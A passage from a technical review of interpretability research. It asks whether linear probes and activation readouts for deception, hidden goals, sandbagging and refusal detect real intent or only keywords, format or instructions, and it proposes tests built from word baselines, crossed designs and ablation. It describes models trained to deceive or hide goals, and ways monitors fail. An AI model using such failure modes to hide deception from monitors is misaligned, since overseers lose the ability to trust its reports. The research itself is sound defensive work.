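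The fall doesn't prove that the activations contained nothing else. A reasoning model does much of its reasoning in its chain of thought, so filtering that text can remove internal evidence along with the words. Separately, fine-tuning can produce a behaviour as a reflex, with no hidden belief to detect. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

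A researcher needs to compare a readout with a method that sees only the text to find out whether the readout adds anything. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) formally states that a monitor can beat a transcript reader only on claims that can be settled from the monitor's input but not from the transcript.

Outperforming a text classifier means less when that classifier is weak. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 for trained probes on XSTest, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier based on words or prompt length. On a second dataset, the gap shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes clearly used more than word counts, at least on XSTest. But a person can tell from the text alone that "How to kill a Python process" is harmless, so beating a word-count classifier doesn't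 show that a probe has found information a reader couldn't get from the prompt.

The text method also needs access to all the text the model has processed. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares probes for a model's decision whether to intervene with a classifier that read only the prompt. The probes did slightly better than the classifier before the model reasoned and much better afterwards. The paper concludes that information about the decision appears during reasoning. This is plausible, but someone who read the reasoning might have found that information too.

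The same question applies to methods that describe activations in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) defines privileged information as information accessible from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The paper tests two such methods on factual questions, such as what a country's currency is. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the better method averaged 64% correct, and so did the same model when it was given the original text and the question. The test therefore could not show that the activations supplied privileged information.

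Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, asked whether a monitor needs the activations from the original conversation. Each monitor was a small set of extra weights added to the model, which is more flexible than a linear probe. In the main task, a user hinted at an answer, and the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers trained separate monitors on the original conversations and on altered replays of them through the same model.

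| Version of the conversation | AUROC, range over four models |
|---|---|
| Paraphrased | 0.87–0.91 |
| Same text packed into one message | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same text with an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| Original | 0.96–0.98 |

The original activations improved on the best replay by at most 0.014, so running the transcript through the model again recovered most of what these monitors used, although that still requires access to the model. The advantage of the original activations was often larger for conversations where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour.

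### Useful monitors and claims about hidden thoughts

Visible text can reasonably count as legitimate evidence. If a system prompt tells a model to fail a test on purpose, a sandbagging monitor should use that instruction. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes another reason to use probes, which is that they take little compute. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

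When a probe is used for monitoring, its catch rate, false alarms and cost matter, and it makes little difference whether its evidence is visible in the text. A probe that follows format is still a poor monitor, because an attacker can change the format and harmless text can share it. A probe that detects openly stated intentions can be a good monitor, but we can't use its score as evidence that a model is hiding a thought.

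Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute similarly distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful auditing tool among many, even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% chance that the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

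Their results favour the weak hope. They trained 13 models to deny in their answers something that the models acknowledged in their chain of thought. Two linear probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models prompted to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. A language model that read the chain of thought did best, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were readable there.

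*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It distinguishes contextual falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in the transcript, from introspective falsehoods, which a reader can identify only by knowing more about the model. For example, "The car has done 40,000 miles" is contextual if a tool has just reported 140,000, while "I have no hidden goal" is usually introspective.

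One study trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled for contextual falsehoods, then tested them on two fine-tuned models that denied having the same hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. With the chain of thought removed, the transcripts were structurally identical, but the strongest probe still separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on data similar to its training set, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

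A reader of the transcripts could only have guessed, so this probe used information beyond the text. A general difference between the two models could explain the result, but that seems less likely because probes also distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997. The probe may instead be detecting that a goal came from the model's training, whether the model denies the goal or admits it, and this is harder to rule out. To count as a lie detector, the probe should also give low scores to honest admissions of the same goal.

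The probe was a small transformer that combined activations from six layers and many tokens. Its success is good evidence that the activations held the information, but it might not be possible to recover that information with a vector averaged from anchor phrases.

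## When a concept is detected but not meant, not used or not a single direction

A readout for deception can mislead us even if it isn't affected by the word "lie" or the layout of an email. The model may be writing about deception without deceiving anyone. The direction may track deception without affecting what the model does. The anchors may cover several kinds of deception that don't share a direction, so their average detects none of them well.

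### Writing about deception and deceiving

A model has to represent deception even when it isn't deceiving anyone, such as when it refuses to lie, translates a liar's words or warns a user about a scam. Linguists make a similar distinction between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who shouts "Fire!" uses the word, while someone who asks how to spell it only mentions it. *Speaking of Language* (2026) includes whether this distinction can be traced in a model's internal representations among its questions for future research.

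Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic behaviour, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations, and got AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

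They also report that the probe sometimes responds to the topic of deception rather than the intent to deceive, and they consider its performance insufficient for a robust defence. The 1% figure comes from chat data unrelated to deception, so it doesn't measure how often the probe flags honest text about deception. Suppose 10,000 honest responses include 200 about fraud, and the probe flags half of those. That would add 100 false alarms, about as many as the other 9,800 responses would produce at the 1% rate.

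*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, tested these probes on honest text that looks deceptive. The model was sarcastic, gave "wrong answers only" as a game, played a medieval peasant, or translated a deceptive line that someone else had written. The probes often had high false-positive rates. In the game, the model deliberately writes false statements, so a probe for false statements should flag them. When the model translates a line, it isn't asserting it, so a flag there is a clearer sign that the probe responds to deceptive content and not to the model's intent.

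*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives an example of the opposite case, in which the model stays honest despite a prompt that invites deception. The prompt told the model to stress Boeing's commitment to safety, even if that meant omitting information. A user then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but a general deception probe flagged the answer. A probe trained on overt lies correctly classified it as honest. The general probe may have been responding to the prompt's pressure to mislead, which was present regardless of how the model answered.

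A probe can detect deception from the activations of a model that is only reading another model's transcript. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and applied linear probes to GLM's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%.

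### An instruction to lie and an actual lie

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested how robust such probes are on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. A logistic regression probe on the last token of the response separated the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size.

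However, between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive responses still contained the correct answer. Kumar scored these separately from the successful lies for the models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, and the AUROC was at least 0.998 for both groups. The probe had therefore detected the instruction to lie, or perhaps an intention that the model failed to carry out, but not whether the answer was false.

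The check for correct answers was a simple text match and made mistakes. For example, one response correctly set the musical *South Pacific* in World War II, but the check counted it as a lie because it didn't contain "WWII". But such mistakes could explain the result only if nearly all the apparent failures to lie were really lies.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the label "the model was told to lie" agrees with the label "the model lied". If half of the examples have each instruction, the rate is

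agreement = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the share of responses that are lies under that instruction. By Kumar's text match, the 27B model lied 61.6% of the time when told to. If it never lied when told to be honest, the agreement is ½ (1 + 0.616), or about 81%. A probe that recognised only the instruction would therefore seem to detect lying with 81% accuracy.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a control experiment that used inserted responses stating no answer, so none of them could be a lie. The probes still separated the honest instructions from the deceptive ones.

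Hollinsworth and colleagues built a test that avoids this problem. They chose multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way all ten times, then added a hint that pushed it towards another answer. They ran each hinted prompt up to 16 times to collect both honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt, which a probe that recognises only the prompt can't tell apart.

Kumar also asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as a pirate's or a five-year-old's. The original probe's AUROC, averaged over the styles, fell to 0.759 for the 4B model and 0.485 for the 27B model. Kumar then trained new probes on data that included four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The table compares the average AUROCs on those last four.

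| Probe | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without styles, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Trained without styles, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Trained with four other styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Kumar attributes the collapse to narrow training data. Adding styles did help, but most of the recovery had already appeared in the second experiment, before Kumar added any. In that experiment, Kumar read layer 34 of the 27B model instead of layer 27, so the choice of layer may matter more than the variety of styles. Writing anchor phrases in several styles is still an easy precaution.

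### Whether the model uses the direction

Even a readout that ranks lies perfectly may detect something that plays no part in producing them. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) gives three further criteria for calling an internal structure a concept. The structure should generalise to new rule systems, hold across domains and models, and help cause the model's judgement.

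The usual test of causation is ablation, which removes a direction from the activations while the model runs. With ĉ as the unit vector for the concept, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h · ĉ) ĉ

For example, let ĉ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (10, 5). The dot product is 10, so ablation subtracts 10ĉ = (6, 8) and leaves (4, −3), which is perpendicular to ĉ. If the model's behaviour then changes, that is some evidence that the behaviour depended on the direction.

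Removing any direction can do some damage, so the experimenter also needs to remove random ones for comparison. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) did this in a model that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear probes could read information about the puzzles from the model's activations, but removing the probes' directions had about as little effect as removing random ones.

Many studies instead test a direction by steering, which means adding it to the activations or subtracting it from them. A large enough change to the activations can alter behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use the direction. One researcher therefore proposed ablating a safety probe's direction to check whether the behaviour depends on it, and applied this check to refusal and sycophancy. The table shows whether ablating each direction reduced the behaviour.

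| Model and behaviour | Difference between means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-2, refusal | No (refusals rose by 3 points) | Yes |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Yes | No |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | No | No at three of four checkpoints |

The mean difference for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.49, so it couldn't detect refusal either. The Gemma-2 case is more worrying for anchor phrases, because a direction built from averages detected refusal well and steered it, but removing that direction did not reduce refusals.

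The researcher's explanation is that a mean difference also contains anything else that differs between the groups, such as formality or sentence length. Suppose the direction has a refusal component of 1 and a perpendicular formality component of 3, written (1, 3). Ablating it from an activation that contains only refusal, (1, 0), leaves (0.9, −0.3), so nine tenths of the refusal component remains.

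The proposed check uses labelled examples to correct for this.

1. Find the direction along which activations vary most within the groups, remove it, and recompute the difference between the means.
2. Take the cosine between the original and corrected directions. If it is at least 0.80, keep the original, and otherwise use the corrected one.
3. Ablate the chosen direction and measure the change in behaviour. If the 95% confidence interval includes zero, treat the direction as unproven.

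For Gemma-2, the cosine was 0.54, and ablating the corrected direction lowered refusals by 17 percentage points. Across 22 test cases, the procedure found all 17 directions that controlled the behaviour and flagged the other five cases.

The researcher chose the 0.80 threshold using the same data, which makes this perfect record less impressive. No case had a cosine between 0.55 and 0.92, so any threshold in that range would have given the same result. The researcher is least confident that the 0.80 threshold will carry over to behaviours other than refusal and sycophancy. Even if ablating a direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may still use that direction, because later layers may rebuild what the experimenter removed.

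### Features that feed the probe and features that feed the output

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced how concept scores for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness arise inside two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Their directions were differences between the mean activations of labelled texts, a method fairly close to anchor averaging.

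To trace the computation, Palit and colleagues replaced part of each layer with a transcoder, a network that reproduces that part's output from a small number of learned features. An attribution graph then shows how strongly each feature contributes to a chosen number, normally the score of the next token. They also made graphs for the dot product with the concept direction. By comparing the two graphs for a prompt, they sorted the features into those that contribute only to the dot product, only to the next-token score, or to both.

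They removed each set in turn. The table shows the change in Gemma-2-2B's concept score and how often its most likely next token changed.

| Concept (starting score) | Probe-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (102.52) | −61.24, 0% | −0.70, 100% | −66.02, 38% |
| Sentiment (28.31) | −40.42, 0% | +0.39, 100% | −27.74, 30% |
| Reasoning (−21.44) | +5.05, 0% | +0.53, 92% | +10.20, 17% |
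| Truthfulness (41.87) | −12.03, 25% | −0.03, 100% | −38.94, 67% |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features cut the score by more than half and never changed the next token. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features changed the next token a quarter of the time, and the shared features mattered most.

Palit and colleagues show that a large part of a concept score can come from features that don't affect the next token. Their broader conclusion, that "knowing" and "saying" rely on separate circuits, goes too far. The sets of features are separate partly by definition, because a feature counts as probe-only if it is missing from the graph for the output. The shared features also had large effects on both measures. And the next token may have little to do with the concept. In one of their examples, a model given a harassment report that quotes an insult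 predicts the word "removed". A feature that doesn't affect that word could still affect whether the model insults someone later in its reply.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) added a control by removing feature sets of equal size. Removing features shared by the probe and the model changed the output much more often than removing probe-only or random features. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score without changing the model's behaviour.

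A model can also use a concept that a probe barely detects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision model that counts objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects affected the model's answer even though linear probes could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, probes read the count well, but changing those activations had no effect on the answer. A low score therefore doesn't show that a concept is inactive, and the layer with the best AUROC may be one where the activations no longer affect the answer.

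A monitor can be useful even if what it measures doesn't cause the behaviour, as long as its score remains correlated with the behaviour. Fine-tuning might break that correlation, and the monitor's owner would need new labelled examples to notice.

### Concepts that need several directions

Kumar also tested whether deception has a single direction by training probes on only the top k principal components.

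| Number of components, k | AUROC, range over four models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609–0.804 |
| 5 | 0.908–0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977–0.997 |

Kumar takes the low scores at k = 1 as a decisive rejection of the single-direction hypothesis. That doesn't follow, because the top component is the direction of greatest variation and not the best direction for detecting deception. A linear probe on five components p₁ to p₅ also gives a single direction:

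w₁(p₁ · h) + … + w₅(p₅ · h) = (w₁p₁ + … + w₅p₅) · h

The full probe, which has an AUROC of at least 0.998, is also a single vector. The table shows that it doesn't lie along the direction of greatest variation.

Another of Kumar's tests found no statistically significant subspace for deception in any of the datasets, even though probes with several components recovered the signal. The test compared the main components of the differences between deceptive and honest activations with those of the same differences after randomly reversing some of their signs. Reversing signs doesn't change the spread around the origin. But PCA normally subtracts the mean first, which removes any component that all the differences share. Random reversals mostly cancel the mean, so the shared component stays in the reversed data. The real data can therefore hardly ever produce stronger components than the reversed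 data, which makes the test's negative result weak evidence against a subspace.

Kumar's better evidence comes from testing each probe on other kinds of deception. These are the AUROCs for the 27B model.

| Trained on | Instructed lies | Role-play | Answers that contradict the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Answers that contradict the model's beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

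If the three kinds had unrelated directions, we would expect scores near 0.5 outside the diagonal. The 0.147 is instead a reversal, probably because the two datasets behind it share some feature that goes with deception in one and with honesty in the other.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a probe that uses two dimensions to separate a statement's truth from its polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated). In an invented example, the first number in each activation depends only on truth, while the second changes sign when the statement is negated.

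| Statement | Activation | Dot product with (1, 2) | Dot product with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

Averaging only affirmative statements gives a direction along (1, 2), which ranks the negated statements in the wrong order. Averaging both affirmative and negated statements gives a direction along (1, 0), which ranks all four statements correctly. A single direction therefore works in this example, but the anchors have to be varied enough to find it.

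Differences in format may also explain part of the poor transfer. Another researcher trained probes on three of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets, using five models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the same dataset and 0.468 on a different dataset. As in the earlier pooling experiment, probes trained on role-play mostly ranked sandbagging answers in reverse, this time in all five models (AUROC 0.157 to 0.273). But the format had changed too, from free dialogue to multiple choice. The small models were also given responses written by the original 70B model, so the result doesn't overturn the original findings.

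Different deception datasets may share a signal. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found that a small subset of principal components from one deception dataset worked almost as well on a second dataset as a probe trained on the second. The subset was hard to choose, because how well a component separated honest from deceptive examples in either dataset wasn't enough to identify it. Using a language model to rate each component's interpretability, without access to the second dataset, partly recovered the right components.

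Until a shared direction is easier to find, a researcher could build a separate anchor direction for each kind of deception and flag any text that scores high on at least one. This would raise the false alarm rate. Five independent readouts that each flag 1% of honest texts would together flag about 4.9% of them.

### Concepts without a stable direction

Some concepts may have no direction that stays the same across settings. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) call a representation f stable if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every change t to the input x that preserves the concept, such as translation. They gave Llama 3.1 models short lists of examples, such as "Big → Small", followed by an item to complete. Each verbal concept, such as antonym, appeared in different languages and as multiple-choice questions.

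They then looked for attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a concept. They scored each head by the rank correlation between its actual similarities and an ideal pattern, with 1 for pairs that share a concept and 0 for all others. The best head for verbal concepts reached 0.75, but no head exceeded 0.16 for "previous" and "next".

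The 70B model could still do many of the tasks. It was 98% accurate at naming the previous or next item in familiar lists such as weekdays, and 62% accurate at finding the item before or after a marker in an arbitrary sequence. It did worse on puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?", where its accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet and 0% when the researchers had made ten or more changes to the alphabet's order.

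A model could represent "next" without a direction for it. In a toy example, spring, summer, autumn and winter lie on a circle at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The steps from each season to the next are (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 1). Every step is the same quarter turn, but the four vectors average to zero, which gives no direction for "next".

Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that the models might represent "previous" and "next" in a nonlinear way like this, which their method would miss. Their comparison also favours the verbal concepts, because an antonym task in English and one in French are more alike than a list of weekdays and a row of symbols.

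The vectors found for verbal concepts came from the three best heads, and they too were only loosely tied to the output. A vector could represent the right concept while the model gave the wrong answer. Adding the antonym vector made antonym answers more likely when a prompt mixed examples of two tasks. When the prompt contained no examples, adding the vector worked only 14% of the time in the 8B model and 2% in the 70B model. Vectors from heads chosen for their effect on the output worked about 50% and 58% of the time, respectively, but they grouped multiple-choice questions together regardless of concept. In this study, the vectors that were better at identifying a concept across formats were worse at producing it without examples.

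## How to test whether a readout is keyword-like

To test whether a readout depends on meaning, words or format, a researcher needs texts in which these vary independently, and other directions to compare it with. The checks below start with the easiest, so the researcher can stop and fix the anchors as soon as the readout fails one.

### Word baselines on the same texts

The researcher first runs a keyword list and a bag-of-words classifier on the same texts as the readout. If they do as well, the researcher can't tell from these texts whether the readout detects more than words. If the readout does clearly better, it must be using something that word counts miss.

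The anchor method also allows a word baseline that needs no labels. A researcher can build a second direction from the same anchors at the embedding layer and compare it with the average of a text's token embeddings. The resulting score ignores word order and context. If it does nearly as well as the middle-layer score, the model's processing of context adds little to the readout.

Another option is to train a bag-of-words model to predict the readout's scores instead of the concept labels. A low correlation between its predictions and the scores on new texts means the readout isn't simply adding up words. A high correlation is harder to interpret, because in ordinary text the words also partly predict the meaning.

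### Crossing the word with the concept

The most informative check uses four groups of texts, covering every combination of the word being present or absent and the concept being present or absent. For example, a readout is keyword-like if it flags 95% of texts that contain a form of "lie" and 5% of all other texts, whatever the texts mean.

| Group (100 texts each) | Example | Flagged | Correct |
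|---|---|---|---|
| Concept and word | She lied to the bank about her income. | 95 | 95 |
| Word only | The lie of the land favours the defenders. | 95 | 5 |
| Concept only | He wound back the mileage before the buyer arrived. | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | The bank opens at nine on Saturdays. | 5 | 95 |

If the test uses only the top and bottom rows, 190 of 200 answers are correct (95%). With all four rows, 200 of 400 are correct (50%).

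Real readouts will usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose another readout flags 95, 60, 70 and 5 texts in the four groups. Its accuracy is 75%, but the separate effects of the word and the concept are more useful:

- Adding the word raises the flag rate by 25 points when the concept is present (95 − 70) and by 55 when it is absent (60 − 5), an average of 40.
- Adding the concept raises it by 35 points when the word is present (95 − 60) and by 65 when it is absent (70 − 5), an average of 50.

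This readout responds almost as strongly to the word as to the concept. In the table, the word has an effect of 90 points on the keyword-like readout, and the concept has an effect of 0.

The word-only group should include denials, quotations and general remarks about lying, as well as other senses of the word. Same-vocabulary pairs like those in Contrastive Intent Probing also work as test texts if the researcher keeps them out of the anchors.

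Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) automated much of this check for SAE latents in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 latents whose activation differed most between reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activate each latent, such as "wait", into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded, depending on the combination.

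For the remaining latents, a language model wrote texts that activated them without containing reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate them. No latent met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Because the language model was searching for failures, its examples show that such texts exist but not how common they are.

The insertion test can also overstate the effect of a word. Ma and colleagues measured the rise in standard deviations, and classified each latent by its strongest response to any of several ways of inserting tokens. Suppose a latent averages 0.1 on ordinary text, 0.2 after the insertion and 5 on real reasoning. If the standard deviation on ordinary text is 0.1, before and after the insertion, the rise counts as a large effect, yet it covers only 2% of the gap between ordinary text and reasoning. For an anchor readout, it would be better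 to report that share:

share = (mean with the word inserted − mean without it) / (mean on concept texts − mean without it)

A share near 1 means that the word alone can produce the whole score.

Ma and colleagues also model a reasoning activation as a fixed cue plus a part that varies from text to text and averages to zero. They show mathematically that a sparse method tends to keep the cue and lose the rest. Under the same assumptions, a plain average would also keep only the cue. But the model leaves out any meaning that all the texts share, and anchor averaging relies on that shared meaning.

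### Other anchors, control concepts and random directions

Next, the researcher writes new anchors that share no content words with the originals. If the first set uses "lied", "misled" and "tricked", the new one might use "cooked the books" and "swore he had never met her". The researcher then scores the same four groups with the direction from each set. If each direction flags mainly the texts that contain its own anchor words, both are keyword-like. If they agree on deceptive texts that contain none of the anchor words, shared wording probably doesn't explain the agreement, but a shared topic such as wrongdoing still could.

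Control concepts can test whether a deception readout is responding to a broader topic. The researcher can build directions for theft, cruelty and secrecy with the same number of anchors and the same baseline. If the theft direction separates deceptive from honest texts almost as well as the deception direction does, the readout probably detects wrongdoing in general. The researcher can also build a direction from other senses of the keyword, such as "the ball had a good lie". If that direction picks out deceptive texts containing "lie" just as well, the word is enough to explain the result.

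Random directions show how well a meaningless direction can do. They should be averages of random sets of unrelated phrases, because vectors of random numbers lack the structure that real activations share. They should also get the same treatment as the real direction, so if the researcher chose the best of 32 layers for deception, each random direction should get its best layer too. If none of 199 random directions matches the deception direction's AUROC, a meaningless direction would do this well at most about once in 200 tries. Luck is then an unlikely explanation, but a keyword-like readout could still pass this test easily.

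### Formats and ablation

Format needs to be varied independently of the concept, just as words do. The two-by-two design that separated benchmark format from evaluation context also works for deception, using honest and deceptive versions of both emails and chat messages. If honest emails score higher on deception than deceptive chat messages, the readout tracks format more than deception. The test is stricter if the anchor phrases come from a format that isn't among the test texts.

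Ablation, which the necessity check for safety probes uses, comes last because it doesn't test what the direction detects. A keyword-like direction could still pass an ablation test, since removing the model's representation of the word "lie" might well change what it writes about lying. A researcher needs ablation only to support a claim about what the model uses.

### A dataset with the concept present and then absent

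Abdelwahab and colleagues tried to remove words and structure that could give away a concept from their training data. They used 30,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg as templates. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote two passages that imitated a template's sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces, "I aim to reach a million followers this year," and Sarah posts, "I need the followers to see this."

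GPT-4o then labelled each example using a written definition of the concept, and the researchers kept only pairs with opposite labels. They also dropped pairs that named the concept or a close synonym, such as "ambitious" or "aspire". GPT-4o was 92% to 98% accurate on examples that people had labelled, so some labels in the datasets are probably wrong.

The experiments cover seven open models from three families (Llama, Gemma and Qwen), although the abstract mentions three models. The table gives the percentage accuracy of linear probes on the last token's activation in Llama-3-8B.

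| Concept | Examples | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 81 | 91 | 92 |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 83 | 90 | 92 |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 79 | 96 | 95 |
| Envy | 15,350 | 84 | 95 | 94 |

The researchers also tested whether the probes could track a concept through a longer text. They had a language model write 50 stories per concept, each with 32 sentences, in which only the two sentences linking the paragraphs expressed the concept. Averaged over the stories, the ambition probe's output rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell below it elsewhere. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same stories to choose the layer that tracked each concept best. In Llama-3-8B, that layer ranged from 7 for democracy to 31 for investigation.

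Their controls would not expose a keyword-like readout. Suppose the ambition probe relied entirely on words such as "goal" and "aim".

- **Random labels.** When the researchers trained probes on random labels and tested them on the real ones, accuracy fell to about 50%. The keyword-like probe would fall too, because random labels break the link between "goal" and ambition.
- **Random text.** Accuracy also fell to about 50% when the training activations came from random tokens. Those no longer contain the right words in the right examples, so the keyword-like probe would fail as well.
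- **Smaller probes.** With the activations compressed to 40 numbers, the ambition probe was still at least 75% accurate in the three layers tested. Forty numbers are also enough to record whether a few words are present.

Other results in the study suggest that words do matter. A probe on the average of a text's embedding-layer vectors, which is close to a bag of words, was 87% accurate for ambition. Filtering out the concept's name also leaves many related words. For example, two of the five sample positives for democracy contain "civic engagement".

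The results on stories don't show whether the readout is keyword-like either. A probe that used the running average of all activations so far stopped tracking the concept, and Abdelwahab and colleagues take this as evidence that the model does more than a bag of words. But a long average dilutes a keyword as much as a concept. A fairer baseline would count words within the current sentence, and its score might rise and fall in the same places as the readout. The ambition probe could be tested more directly with sentences such as "His goal came in the last minute", which uses "goal" in a different sense, and "She was on the ice by four every morning", which suggests ambition without naming it.

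### Control tasks and positive results

The random-label control is related to earlier work by Hewitt and Liang (2019). In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, they examined whether a probe's high accuracy reflects the model's activations or the probe's own ability to learn a task. They studied probes that label words by part of speech. Such a probe can label "walk" correctly just by memorising that it is usually a verb, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out.

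In a control task, each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, in both the training and the test data. "Walk" might always be an adjective. The labels have no connection with grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising and memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

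The table shows results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, an older language model.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The linear and neural network probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can memorise far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4) than those on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so probes there may rely on it more.

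Two later papers question the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that a simple look-up table, with no learned parameters, can solve a control task for every word it has seen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. That is less of a drawback when testing whether a readout is keyword-like, because the test is partly meant to measure how easily a probe can read word identity from the activations.

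*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy and treats a high value as a sign that the activations encode the property. That inference is unreliable when a few words predict the label. Doing well on a control task requires memorising thousands of arbitrary word-label pairs, but a keyword-like deception probe only has to detect the word "lie". An average of 20 anchor phrases can memorise very little, so it would probably have high selectivity even if it detected nothing but that word.

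As a control, Abdelwahab and colleagues instead trained probes on random labels and tested them on the real labels, so almost any probe would score about 50%, however much it could memorise.

### The detectability threshold and negative results

Control tasks help show whether a positive result can be trusted. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) examine when a negative result is informative. They trained linear probes to detect gender, race, religion and age in six open models. When every sentence contained a marker such as "man" or "woman", the AUROC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of 300 sentences had a marker and the rest had random labels, it was 0.67 to 0.73. The models were the same, so the lower AUROC doesn't mean that they held less information about the markers.

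Their theory has three main quantities. The fraction of texts with a marker is α, the number of test texts is n, and s is the distance between the centres of the two marked groups, in standard deviations. The highest possible AUROC is then

AUROC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The three terms cover pairs of texts in which both, one or neither has a marker. With α = 0.3 and a very large s, the formula gives 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755, a little above the measured values.

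For a score with no information, the AUROC on held-out texts varies around 0.5 with standard deviation

σ₀ = √[(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)]

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative texts. Combining the two formulas gives the smallest fraction of marked texts that a test can reliably detect when the signal is weak:

α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

For a 5% false-positive rate, z₁ is 1.645, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, z₂ is 0.842. With s = 1 and 400 texts, the threshold α* is about 0.25. If fewer than a quarter of the texts carry the signal, a negative result is "underpowered", in Hai and Li's terms, and is not evidence that the model is unbiased. Halving the threshold takes four times as many texts.

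The formulas assume that:

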